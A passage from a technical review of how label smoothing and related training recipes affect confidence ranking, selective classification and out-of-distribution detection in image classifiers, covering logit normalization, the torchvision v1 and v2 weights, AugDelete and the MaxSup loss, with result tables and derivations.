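The models that improved on ImageNet improved by similar amounts on ImageNetV2. For one ResNet-50, Cattelan and Silva also measured how much coverage it had to give up to regain its original accuracy of 80.8%:

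| Test set | Accuracy on all images | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy: maximum softmax probability | Temperature tuned for AURC | Logit normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |

On the corrupted images, normalization let the model answer about six more images in every hundred at the same accuracy. The gain on ImageNetV2 was smaller, and tuning the temperature gave no gain.

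The normalized AURC was worse on shifted data for every classifier. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to lower accuracy, because less accurate models also tend to have a worse normalized AURC on the original data, and the shifted results followed the same relationship. The relative advantage of normalization persisted on shifted data, but a threshold chosen on clean images would not guarantee the same risk on corrupted ones. All of these images belong to the training classes, so the tests do not measure how well the score detects OOD inputs.

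### Repairing models trained with smoothing

Results from the public models show that normalization often helps, but not whether it corrects the effect of smoothing. Xia and colleagues could test this on the networks they had trained identically except for α. They chose p from 1 to 8 using 10,000 held-out ImageNet validation images for classification and 100 street-scene images for segmentation.

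Normalization greatly improved the smoothed ResNet-50, and it brought the smoothed transformer and segmentation network close to their cross-entropy counterparts. It barely changed the cross-entropy models. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Because normalization doesn't change the predicted classes, a developer can keep the accuracy gained from smoothing and still recover most of the lost ability to rank predictions by confidence.

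These results make smoothing a good candidate for the cause of the defect shared by the public models, but it is probably not the only cause. The published AURC and error rates of the ImageNet ResNet-50 correspond to a normalized AURC of about 0.18 with cross-entropy, 0.23 with smoothing at α = 0.1, and 0.26 at α = 0.3. The public ResNet-50 that Cattelan and Silva tested started at 0.32, and EfficientNet-V2-XL at 0.44. Smoothing at the usual strength in a simple training recipe therefore does much less harm than is present in the worst public models. Mixup and CutMix, which also soften labels, or an interaction between smoothing and longer training might account for some of the difference.

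In the street scene where the smoothed network had confidently labelled part of the sidewalk as road, normalization greatly reduced its confidence in that error relative to its other predictions. The smoothed network tended to assign high confidence across large areas and lower it abruptly near the edges of objects, so when it misplaced an edge, the misclassified pixels could rank among its most confident. Normalization lowered the rank of many of these pixels.

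Normalization did not correct every confident error. In a second scene, Xia and colleagues found that it helped with errors along boundaries, but confidence stayed high in a misclassified area in the bottom right corner. In a third, a large misclassified area kept its high confidence rank in both the cross-entropy and the smoothed model, even after normalization. Much of this area lay where the texture of a median strip changed, so the correct label may itself be uncertain. Since the cross-entropy model was also confident there, smoothing cannot be the only cause of the error, and there is little reason to expect a method that reverses the effect of smoothing to fix it.

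### Two explanations

Cattelan and Silva found that normalization helped less confident models the most, while models that gave many predictions a confidence above 0.999 tended to rank their predictions well already. This contradicted their initial expectation that normalization worked by correcting overconfidence. They had reasoned that if overfitting produced very large logits in some regions of the data, the network might also make more errors there, and dividing by the norm would penalize those predictions.

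They therefore proposed that normalization corrects a kind of underconfidence, in which the network gives too much probability to the least likely classes. In the earlier example of a top logit of 8 and 999 others at 0, the small logits together reduce the softmax confidence to 0.75, although no other class has a logit close to the top one. With p = 5, the top logit adds 8⁵ = 32,768 to the sum inside the norm and the others add almost nothing, so the normalized score is practically 1.

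Subtracting the mean helps because it places most of the small logits near zero, where raising them to a power makes them negligible. In EfficientNet-B3, the logits ranked 100th and below together contributed twice as much to the softmax sum as the second-largest logit. Under normalization they contributed only 2.4% as much, and 0.5% with a tuned temperature.

The relationship to temperature scaling can be made exact. At temperature T, with p = 1/T, the maximum softmax probability equals

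(exp(z_max) / ‖exp(z)‖_p)^p

where ‖exp(z)‖_p is the p-norm of the exponentials of all the logits. Raising the ratio to the power p does not change the ranking, so temperature scaling amounts to p-norm normalization applied to the exponentials instead of the logits. Lowering the temperature and raising p both concentrate the score on the largest logits, which is why the two methods help the same models.

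Leaving out the exponential lets normalization discard the smallest logits without discarding the larger ones. Suppose the second- and third-largest logits are 8 and 7. With p = 5, the 7 contributes 51% as much to the norm as the 8. In the softmax at a temperature of 0.2, which corresponds to p = 5, it contributes less than 1% as much. A low temperature can therefore remove the unreliable logits, but it can also nearly eliminate the contribution of a third class that is a real competitor.

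Xia and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it doesn't separate underconfidence in the calibration sense, which concerns averages, from a poor ranking of individual predictions. They also point out that explaining a better ranking requires showing that normalization treats correct and wrong predictions differently. Discounting small logits would not improve the ranking if it raised confidence in all predictions equally.

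They explain this by the pattern they had found in smoothed networks, where wrong predictions have higher max logits than correct ones with the same softmax confidence. If normalization lowers the score when the max logit is higher, it will rank errors lower relative to correct predictions. The cross-entropy ResNet-50 showed almost none of this pattern, which explains why normalization helps smoothed networks but not networks trained with plain cross-entropy.

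The unnormalized max logit has the opposite effect because it ranks predictions with higher max logits as more reliable. This may explain its poor normalized AURC of 0.768 on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

### The proof and what centring removes

Xia and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Take logits that are all positive and not all equal, and add the same positive number η to each. The softmax probabilities do not change, but the normalized score without centring falls for any p of at least 1. To see why, divide the numerator and denominator of the score by the max logit:

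uncentred score = 1 / (Σ_k (z_k / z_max)^p)^(1/p)

The ratio for the top logit is always 1. For any smaller positive logit, adding η raises the ratio from z_k / z_max to (z_k + η) / (z_max + η), so the sum grows and the score falls. For example, the logits (5, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (6, 3, 3, 3, 3) both give a softmax confidence of 0.834, but their uncentred scores at p = 2 are 0.781 and 0.707.

In practice, logits are often negative. Xia and colleagues argue that this matters little because, in their smoothed ResNet-50, the largest logits, fewer than ten and all positive, dominate both the softmax and the norm. They also tested the effect directly and found that, among predictions with similar softmax confidence, the normalized score nearly always fell as the max logit rose.

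However, the theorem concerns a uniform shift, which the first step of the method removes. Subtracting the mean turns both (5, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (6, 3, 3, 3, 3) into (2.4, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), with the same score of 0.894. The theorem therefore can't explain why the centred method ranks predictions better. The trained networks also show little uniform shift. The average logit of the smoothed ResNet-50 was close to zero and varied by only about 0.001 between images, so centring hardly changed its scores.

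Cattelan and Silva point out that centring also makes it possible to compute the score from the softmax probabilities alone. The logarithm of each probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and subtracting the mean removes this constant. The full set of softmax probabilities therefore still contains the information that logit normalization uses. The maximum softmax probability lacks this information because it does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes, so the useful information must lie in how the other logits are distributed.

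An example with five classes shows the effect of shape. Both of these sets of logits already have a mean of zero:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Normalized score, p = 2 | Gap between top two | Softmax confidence at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) | 0.834 | 0.894 | 3.0 | 0.990 |
| (3.93, 2.28, −2.07, −2.07, −2.07) | 0.834 | 0.679 | 1.65 | 0.964 |

In the first prediction, the four other classes share the remaining probability equally. In the second, nearly all of it goes to one class, which the network may well have confused with the predicted one. The maximum softmax probability is the same for both. The normalized score, the gap and the lower temperature all rank the second prediction much lower, which explains why the latter two, simpler methods recover so much of the loss. The second prediction also has the higher max logit, as Xia and colleagues'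 explanation requires, but the difference comes from how the logits are spread across the classes, not from a uniform shift.

The connection between shape and max logit holds generally. After centring, the max logit is

z_max − μ = log p_max − (1/K) Σ_k log p_k

At a fixed confidence p_max, the max logit is lowest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally, and it rises as their shares become more uneven.

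The last term of the formula, including its minus sign, is the uniform-distribution penalty from the smoothed loss. This penalty trains the network to spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. If the network does this better on images it classifies correctly than on those it confuses with another class, an uneven spread becomes a sign of error. One-hot cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the labelled class, so it does not directly train the network to divide the rest in any particular way. This would fit the weaker pattern in the cross-entropy models, although neither study measured how evenly the probabilities were spread.

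In a smoothed network, many small logits often lower the confidence of a correct prediction, while a few large competing logits lower that of a wrong one. Normalization reduces the effect of the small logits but not of the large competing ones, so it ranks correct predictions above wrong ones that had the same softmax confidence. Cattelan and Silva describe this mechanism, and the difference Xia and colleagues found between right and wrong predictions explains why it improves the ranking.

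Smoothing may not be the only cause of this difference. Cattelan and Silva also trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and only random crops and flips as augmentation, and logit normalization again gave the best risk-coverage curve of the methods they compared. Normalization made little difference for the cross-entropy DenseNet that Xia and colleagues trained on the same dataset. The two networks differ in architecture and training schedule, so it is unclear why only one benefited. A developer therefore can't decide whether to use normalization from the training loss alone and should compare the scores with and without it on held-out data.

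## Tracing poor out-of-distribution detection to training recipes, 2023 to 2026

Xia and colleagues' results on selective classification don't settle whether label smoothing also harms OOD detection in large models, because a score that misses many of a network's mistakes can still detect unfamiliar images well. Researchers therefore had to test OOD detection separately, and they first needed better test images.

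### Test images that are really unfamiliar

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, images that belong to none of them are hard to collect. In *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein showed that most of the usual test sets for ImageNet were severely flawed, because a significant share of their images did show ImageNet classes. (This is Maximilian Müller, not the Müller of the 2019 study of label smoothing.)

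Contaminated test sets lower the scores of good detectors. If one in ten "unfamiliar" images shows a familiar class, a perfect detector would rank those images like any other familiar ones, so its AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 instead of 1. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, its false positive rate (the share of "unfamiliar" images it accepts, where lower is better) would be about 9.5%.

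Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement dataset called NINCO and cleaned it by hand. It is a hard test because some of its classes closely resemble ImageNet classes. They also provided "unit tests", synthetic images resembling noise that any good detector should reject easily.

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, evaluated 296 vision transformers on both kinds of images. Of these, 222 came from a collection trained on ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k. The rest started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and differed in how they were fine-tuned on ImageNet.

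Among the transformers trained only on ImageNet, more accurate models were better at rejecting NINCO images by max logit (correlation 0.88). The best results on NINCO came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21k and a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features. This score's false positive rate on NINCO was below 30% for the best models, while the max logit's ranged from roughly 45% to 60%.

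However, the distance score was sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate. For one pretrained model, a learning rate of 0.01 gave false positive rates of 31.9% on NINCO and 0% on the unit tests, while 0.03 gave 34.1% and 48.1%. Accuracy differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would not have noticed that the detector accepted about half of the noise images in the unit tests.

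The study provides little evidence about label smoothing. About half of the CLIP-based models were trained without it, and the rest with a randomly chosen strength of up to 0.25. But mixup, weight decay, learning rate and training length also varied, and Müller and Hein report no separate result for smoothing.

### More accurate weights that detect less

Xiong, Xu and Yao examined smoothing more directly in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (ICCV 2025). They began with torchvision, the public collection that supplied many of the models in earlier benchmarks. Torchvision offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for many of its networks. The v2 weights are more accurate, but nearly all leading OOD detection methods use v1.

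They compared the two sets on five test sets, divided into two groups. The near group (NINCO and SSB-Hard) contains objects similar to ImageNet's. The far group (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) is easier to tell apart from ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC of the two groups, with the max logit as the score.

| Network | Accuracy, v1 | Accuracy, v2 | AUROC, v1 | AUROC, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
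| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 80.9% | 0.830 | 0.728 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 81.2% | 0.839 | 0.757 |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.5% | 81.6% | 0.839 | 0.674 |
| RegNet | 80.4% | 83.0% | 0.834 | 0.753 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.2% | 0.803 | 0.773 |

Detection got worse for every network, with the partial exception of MobileNetV2, the smallest, whose AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.739 on the near group but fell from 0.887 to 0.807 on the far group. Xiong and colleagues say the trend also holds for transformers, but they list only v2 weights for these, so there is no older version to compare.

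The v1 recipe uses only simple changes to the training images, such as crops and flips. The v2 recipe adds label smoothing with α = 0.1, mixup and CutMix. It also adds random erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen change such as a shift in brightness. v2 also trains the network for longer, adjusts the weight decay and uses a moving average of the weights.

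### One change at a time

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and added these changes one by one. The supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* has a table of averages over three runs. It includes the max logit and a nearest-neighbour score like the one Bahri and colleagues used, but based only on the features in the last layer before the logits.

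| Change to the v1 recipe | Accuracy | AUROC, max logit | AUROC, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Mixup | 87.1% | 0.865 | 0.861 |
| CutMix | 86.3% | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.9% | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| Smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 86.9% | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| Random erasing | 86.5% | 0.868 | 0.858 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.0% | 0.868 | 0.857 |
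| Longer training | 87.0% | 0.870 | 0.865 |
| Averaged weights | 86.4% | 0.878 | 0.864 |
| Full v2 recipe | 88.1% | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Label smoothing alone lowered the max logit's AUROC by 3 percentage points while slightly improving accuracy. Random erasing and TrivialAugment, which alter the images but not the labels, lowered AUROC by at most 0.3 points. Together, the three methods that soften labels reduced it by 3.7 points, about three quarters of the full recipe's 5.1-point drop.

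Xiong and colleagues use "mixup" to mean mixup and CutMix combined, and they mainly blame this combination and label smoothing for poor out-of-distribution detection. When tested separately, CutMix harmed detection more than label smoothing did, while ordinary mixup had little effect at torchvision's setting. This supports the earlier suspicion that CutMix contributed to the poor ranking of some public models. Ordinary mixup also became harmful when the researchers blended the images more strongly, with an AUROC of 0.818 at the highest setting.

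Smoothing reduced the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.841 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.804 to 0.794 on CIFAR-100. Lee and Cheon had also found less damage with 100 classes than with ten. But the AUROC fell more on ImageNet-200, which has the most classes of the three, than on CIFAR-100, so the number of classes can't be the only factor.

On ImageNet-200, most of the damage from label smoothing was already present at α = 0.1 and did not grow between 0.1 and 0.5. The AUROC was 0.840 at α = 0.1, 0.845 at 0.25 and 0.847 at 0.5. It fell to 0.813 at 0.95, where accuracy also dropped sharply, to 75.3%. The supplement nevertheless describes these results as showing that larger values cause larger losses.

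Some of the published tables also disagree about which results belong to label smoothing and which to mixup. One in the main paper gives mixup the same AUROC and accuracy that the supplement gives label smoothing. For CIFAR-10, two tables in the supplement swap the results for the two methods. The figures above follow the assignment that most tables support, but both methods lower the AUROC under either assignment.

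These runs isolate the effect of smoothing well, but only on an 18-layer network and at most 200 classes. The drop for the ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet was twice as large (10.2 points), but Xiong and colleagues did not retrain that network with and without smoothing, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from smoothing.

### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examines whether the problem extends beyond torchvision, using a larger set of models. It compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, that differ mainly in their training recipes. These include various augmentations, self-supervised learning, newer recipes designed for accuracy, and adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to fool the network.

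They tested each model with 21 detectors on eight test sets: the five that Xiong and colleagues used, two sets of small greyscale pictures (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), and NINCO's synthetic unit tests.

Averaged over all detectors, OOD detection first improved with accuracy and then got worse. The rank correlation was 0.38 for models up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, a range that consists mostly of adversarially trained models. Above that, it was −0.08. Such a weak correlation says little about accuracy in general, and individual recipes differed far more:

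| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (adversarial training with no perturbation) | 75.9% | 0.035 | 0.889 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.019 | 0.897 |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 0.029 | 0.881 |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 0.204 | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.188 | 0.797 |
| Torchvision v2 | 80.9% | 0.413 | 0.743 |

AugMix, which combines altered versions of the same image, improved both accuracy and detection, so higher accuracy doesn't have to worsen detection. Torchvision's v2 recipe produced the most accurate of the 56 models, but that model had the second-lowest mean AUROC, above only one that had undergone strong adversarial training.

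None of the 56 models adds only label smoothing to an ordinary recipe. Smoothing appears only within larger recipes such as torchvision v2, so the study can't measure its separate effect. RegMixup trains on blended images, as mixup does, but also on the originals with their ordinary labels, and it largely avoids mixup's drop in detection performance. This suggests that detection suffers less when the network still sees unblended images with one-hot labels, which label smoothing removes entirely.

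The torchvision v2 model has a calibration error of 0.413. It misclassifies 19% of images, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.19 of that error, and most of it must come from underconfidence. The model's training recipe combines label smoothing with other methods that soften labels, and the model has both poor calibration and poor OOD detection.

### Why familiar images may lose their lead

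The smoothed loss suggests how the damage could arise. With 200 classes and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 7.5. If the logits average about zero, as they do in Xia and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50, the max logit should also be close to 7.5 for a familiar image that the model fits well.

Cross-entropy without label smoothing doesn't limit the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. A model trained this way might assign three familiar images max logits of 12, 16 and 20, and an unfamiliar one 10. Smoothing would pull the familiar images' max logits towards 7.5. If the unfamiliar image's max logit dropped to 5, it would still rank below them, but if it dropped only to 8, it would rank above all three. The smoothed loss penalises familiar images for exceeding the target gap, but it can't do the same for unfamiliar images because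 training includes none.

Crowding alone does no harm if the order of the scores stays the same. Xiong and colleagues prove that the AUROC can only stay the same or fall if familiar images lose a larger fraction of their max logit than unfamiliar ones. Let s_f and s_u be the max logits of a familiar and an unfamiliar image before smoothing, both positive, and r_f and r_u the fractions that they lose. A correctly ordered pair changes places when

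s_f / s_u < (1 − r_u) / (1 − r_f)

For example, suppose familiar images lose 30% and unfamiliar ones 20%, which makes the right-hand side about 1.14. A familiar image at 10 then falls to 7.0 and an unfamiliar one at 9 falls to 7.2, so their order flips. A familiar image at 12 falls to 8.4 and stays ahead of the unfamiliar one. No wrongly ordered pair becomes correctly ordered, so nothing offsets the flips.

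The measured logits fit this account. On ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup lowered the max logits of both familiar and unfamiliar images, but by a larger fraction for familiar ones. Random erasing and TrivialAugment barely affected detection or the max logits. Krumpl and colleagues found that models trained with mixup, CutMix or the torchvision v2 recipe had narrower distributions of max logits, with more overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

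However, the proof assumes that all images in a group lose the same fraction, or at least that every familiar image loses a larger fraction than every unfamiliar one. A difference in averages doesn't establish this. The proof also assumes the unequal loss without explaining it.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the fall in max logits to the suppression that Xia and colleagues calculated for correct predictions. They apply it to every prediction, although it holds only when the network classifies the training image correctly. Like the earlier argument, theirs covers only training images, so it doesn't show why max logits fall less for unfamiliar images.

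Bahri and colleagues argued that the same kind of contraction could help a distance-based score. Familiar inputs should have small distances but large max logits, so a larger proportional decrease for familiar inputs improves the ranking by distance and worsens the ranking by max logit.

### Softmax, logits and features

How much detection worsens depends on what the detector takes as input. The table compares seven scores from Xiong and colleagues' experiments, with results averaged over near and far test sets. The ImageNet-200 columns isolate the effect of label smoothing, while the ResNet-50 columns show the effect of the whole v2 recipe on the full ImageNet.

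| Score | What it reads | ImageNet-200, cross-entropy | ImageNet-200, smoothing | ResNet-50, v1 | ResNet-50, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Softmax | – | – | 0.806 | 0.770 |
| GEN | Softmax | 0.875 | 0.854 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Max logit | Logits | 0.870 | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.728 |
| Energy | Logits | 0.867 | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.529 |
| ViM | Logits and features | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.570 |
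| NNGuide | Logits and features | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.867 | 0.658 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.806 | 0.799 |

The harm is largest for scores that depend on the size of the logits. Detection with the energy score fell almost to chance on the v2 ResNet-50. GEN, a variant of entropy computed from the largest softmax probabilities, lost much less, and Krumpl and colleagues also found that it hardly declined among the more accurate models. Nearest-neighbour distances were almost unaffected. NNGuide also uses features, but it still degraded because it multiplies feature similarity by energy.

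Rewriting energy in terms of confidence may help to explain its collapse:

energy = max logit − log(maximum softmax probability)

The second term raises the energy when confidence is low, which partly cancels the effect of a low max logit. With 1,000 classes and all logits but the top one at 0, top logits of 15 and 13 give energies of almost exactly 15 and 13. Top logits of 7 and 5 give energies of about 7.6 and 7.0, so the gap shrinks from 2 to about 0.6. Smoothing brings logits down into this range, where differences in the max logit hardly affect the energy and variation among the many smaller logits can outweigh them.

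Label smoothing can also degrade feature-based scores. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.813 to 0.800, a slightly larger drop than for the max logit. It made little difference on CIFAR-10. Smoothing did not improve the nearest-neighbour score on any of the three datasets, so the benefit Bahri and colleagues found in small networks did not carry over to these larger ones. Their detector also used several layers, which could explain some of the difference.

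A more basic objection to softmax and logit scores is that they mainly reflect uncertainty about which class an input belongs to, rather than whether it belongs to any of them, because a classifier learns to distinguish its classes from one another. A blurred photograph that could show either a beagle or a basset hound gets low confidence, even though both breeds are training classes. An animal outside the training classes can get high confidence if it looks clearly more like a beagle than like any other class. This can happen even if the network has learned its task perfectly.

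Krumpl and colleagues provide evidence for this by treating correctly and wrongly classified familiar images separately. The figures are averages over the 56 models:

| Score | AUROC: correct against unfamiliar | AUROC: misclassified against unfamiliar | AUROC: correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
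| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The maximum softmax probability often fails to separate familiar images that the network misclassifies from unfamiliar ones. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at several layers with those of the training data, separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones equally well whether or not the network classifies the familiar ones correctly. But it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, so it would be useless for selective classification. A system that needs to catch both errors and unfamiliar inputs may need two scores.

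Smoothing thus damages scores that were already limited, though still useful. With ResNet-50's v1 weights, the max logit had an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.806 for the nearest-neighbour score. The nearest-neighbour score was higher only with the v2 weights, so ranking detectors on a single model can be misleading. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the combination of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 7% for the choice of detector alone.

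### Retraining only the last layer

If the damage is mostly in the logits, it might be possible to repair it without retraining the whole network. Xiong and colleagues propose a method called AugDelete, which works in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network once, without mixup or other augmentation, and store the features from the layer before the logits.
2. Keep the rest of the network fixed and continue training the last layer on these features with one-hot labels and ordinary cross-entropy.
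3. Replace the old last layer with the new one and apply any logit-based detector.

AugDelete raised the v2 ResNet-50's max-logit AUROC from 0.728 to 0.831, about the same as v1's. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.3%, still four points above v1. Contaminated test sets can't be the main cause of the v2 model's poor detection, because AUROC recovered after retraining on the same test images, with nearly the same accuracy.

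The false positive rate recovered less completely. It was 53% with v1, 85% with v2 and 63% after AugDelete, so a system with this threshold would still accept more unfamiliar images than with v1. NNGuide also remained well below its v1 level, at 0.775 compared with 0.867. AugDelete can't change the nearest-neighbour score because it leaves the features unchanged.

AUROC also rose for transformers, from 0.759 to 0.859 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.802 to 0.860 for the small Swin Transformer, with accuracy losses of 0.3 points or less. MobileNetV2 was again an exception, losing two points of accuracy and ending up less accurate than its v1 version.

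These gains come from removing the effects of the whole v2 recipe. Results for networks trained with label smoothing alone were more mixed:

| Training set | Cross-entropy | Smoothing | Smoothing, then AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.841 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.870 | 0.840 | 0.849 |

AugDelete more than reversed the drop in detection performance on CIFAR-10 and nearly reversed it on CIFAR-100, but it reversed less than a third of the drop on ImageNet-200. Xiong and colleagues attribute the remainder to damage in the features. Yet detection with the nearest-neighbour score had barely worsened on ImageNet-200, so the features must still have contained much of the information needed to recognise unfamiliar images. Training the last layer only to separate the familiar classes may not teach it to turn that information into a lower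 max logit.

AugDelete requires more data than logit normalization, which needs only a few hundred labelled images on ImageNet. AugDelete gave a significant improvement with 10% of the ImageNet training set, or about 128,000 images, and the gains levelled off at 20% to 30%. Retraining the whole network for the same number of passes, instead of just the last layer, brought little or no further benefit. For the Swin Transformer, it gave a lower AUROC (0.825) than retraining only the last layer (0.860).

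Xiong and colleagues also developed AugRevise, a recipe for training from scratch. It omits label smoothing, adds a loss term that keeps the logits of clear images above those of blended ones, and ends with AugDelete. On ImageNet-200, it reached an AUROC of 0.879 and an accuracy of 87.7%, both better than the v1 recipe. Adding label smoothing back lowered these to 0.872 and 87.3%. This drop is much smaller than the 3 points caused by smoothing under the v1 recipe, so the size of the harm depends on the rest of the training as well as on α.

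## Changing the training loss instead, 2022 to 2026

AugRevise avoids the damage from label smoothing by not using it. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps a penalty on confidence but applies it to a different logit. Zhou, Li and colleagues proposed this loss after splitting the smoothed loss into parts that behave differently on right and wrong predictions.

### Smoothing as a penalty on the labelled logit

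The cross-entropy against a target distribution q equals log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k q_k z_k. With a one-hot label, the last sum is z_y, the logit of the labelled class. With smoothing, it is (1 − α) z_y + α z̄, where z̄ is the mean of all K logits. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

smoothed loss = one-hot cross-entropy + α (z_y − z̄)

Smoothing therefore adds a penalty on the labelled class's lead over the mean logit. The gradient of this penalty is the suppression gradient for one-hot labels.

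Zhou and colleagues divide the penalty according to whether the other logits lie below or above the labelled one:

α (z_y − z̄) = (α/K) Σ (z_y − z_m) over logits z_m below z_y + (α/K) Σ (z_y − z_n) over logits z_n above z_y

They call the first part regularization and the second error amplification. When the prediction is right, no logit lies above z_y, so only the first part remains, and it restrains confidence. When the prediction is wrong, the second part is negative and decreases as the wrong logits rise further above z_y, so lowering this part of the loss strengthens the error.

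Suppose a model gives a photograph labelled "basset hound" a logit of 5 for "beagle", 3 for "basset hound" and 0 for each of eight other classes. With α = 0.1, the first part is 0.01 × 8 × 3 = 0.24 and the second is 0.01 × (3 − 5) = −0.02, for a total of 0.22.

The second part contributes little when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes and one wrong class scored above the labelled one, the first part pushes the labelled logit down with a gradient of 0.0998 and the second with 0.0001. Most of the harm on a wrong prediction therefore comes from the first part, called regularization, which lowers the labelled logit and barely changes the top one. Zhou and colleagues list this effect separately, as inconsistent regularization.

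### MaxSup's gradients

MaxSup, short for Max Suppression, replaces the labelled logit in the penalty with the largest one:

MaxSup loss = one-hot cross-entropy + α (z_max − z̄)

In an example with ten classes and α = 0.1, a network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.6, "basset hound" 0.3 and the other eight classes 0.1 in total. The table shows the gradients on the two main logits. Training raises a logit whose gradient is negative and lowers one whose gradient is positive.

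| Label | Logit | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle (prediction right) | Beagle | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| | Basset hound | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Basset hound (prediction wrong) | Beagle | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| | Basset hound | −0.70 | −0.61 | −0.71 |

Smoothing and MaxSup are identical when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the difference between the two gradients sets how fast beagle's lead shrinks. That difference is 1.30 with cross-entropy, 1.20 with smoothing and 1.40 with MaxSup. "Error amplification" therefore means that smoothing corrects the mistake more slowly than cross-entropy does, not that it makes the mistake worse. MaxSup corrects it faster than cross-entropy.

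MaxSup appears to directly address the uneven suppression that Xia and colleagues identified. For an ambiguous input, the expected MaxSup loss over its possible labels is lowest when the predicted probability of the top class equals its true probability minus α(1 − 1/K). With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the reduction is 0.0999 whether the true probability is 0.95 or 0.60. Label smoothing would subtract 0.0949 in the first case and 0.0599 in the second.

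Near ties are an exception. If two classes have true probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, the MaxSup loss is lowest when the network gives each about 0.45, which leaves the predicted class undecided. Perfectly fitted label smoothing would still rank the more likely class first. This affects only inputs whose top two class probabilities are within α of each other, and a selective classifier would reject most of those inputs.

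A more serious limit is that MaxSup and label smoothing differ only on training examples the network misclassifies. On an example with a one-hot label, both losses have the same minimum, at the same finite logit gap. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the two losses produce almost the same gradients. Any benefit of MaxSup over smoothing must then come from earlier in training or from the few images the network still gets wrong.

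### What the MaxSup experiments measure

Zhou and colleagues presented MaxSup at NeurIPS in 2025. Their main comparison measures accuracy on ImageNet. They trained each network from scratch and raised α linearly during training for both label smoothing and MaxSup. They trained the transformer, DeiT-Small, without mixup or CutMix.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
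| ResNet-18 | 69.1% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.0% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| DeiT-Small | 74.4% | 76.1% | 76.5% |

MaxSup beat label smoothing by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.17 points for the two methods. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.8 points for ResNet-18 but only 0.2 to 0.3 for the other three convolutional networks, which is about the size of the variation between runs. One would expect smaller gains if those networks fit almost all their training labels, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

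An ablation on DeiT-Small was meant to show that error amplification lowers accuracy. Cross-entropy reached 74.21%, smoothing 75.91%, the regularization part alone 75.98% and MaxSup 76.12%. Adding only the error amplification part to cross-entropy gave 73.63%. But that version divides the sum by the number of logits above the labelled one, whereas smoothing divides it by K. When only one wrong class has a logit above the labelled one, the penalty is 1,000 times as strong as in the smoothed loss. Removing the term at the strength it has in smoothing raised accuracy by at most 0.07 points, which is within the noise. The ablation is better evidence for penalizing the top logit than for the claim that the error amplification term itself lowers accuracy.

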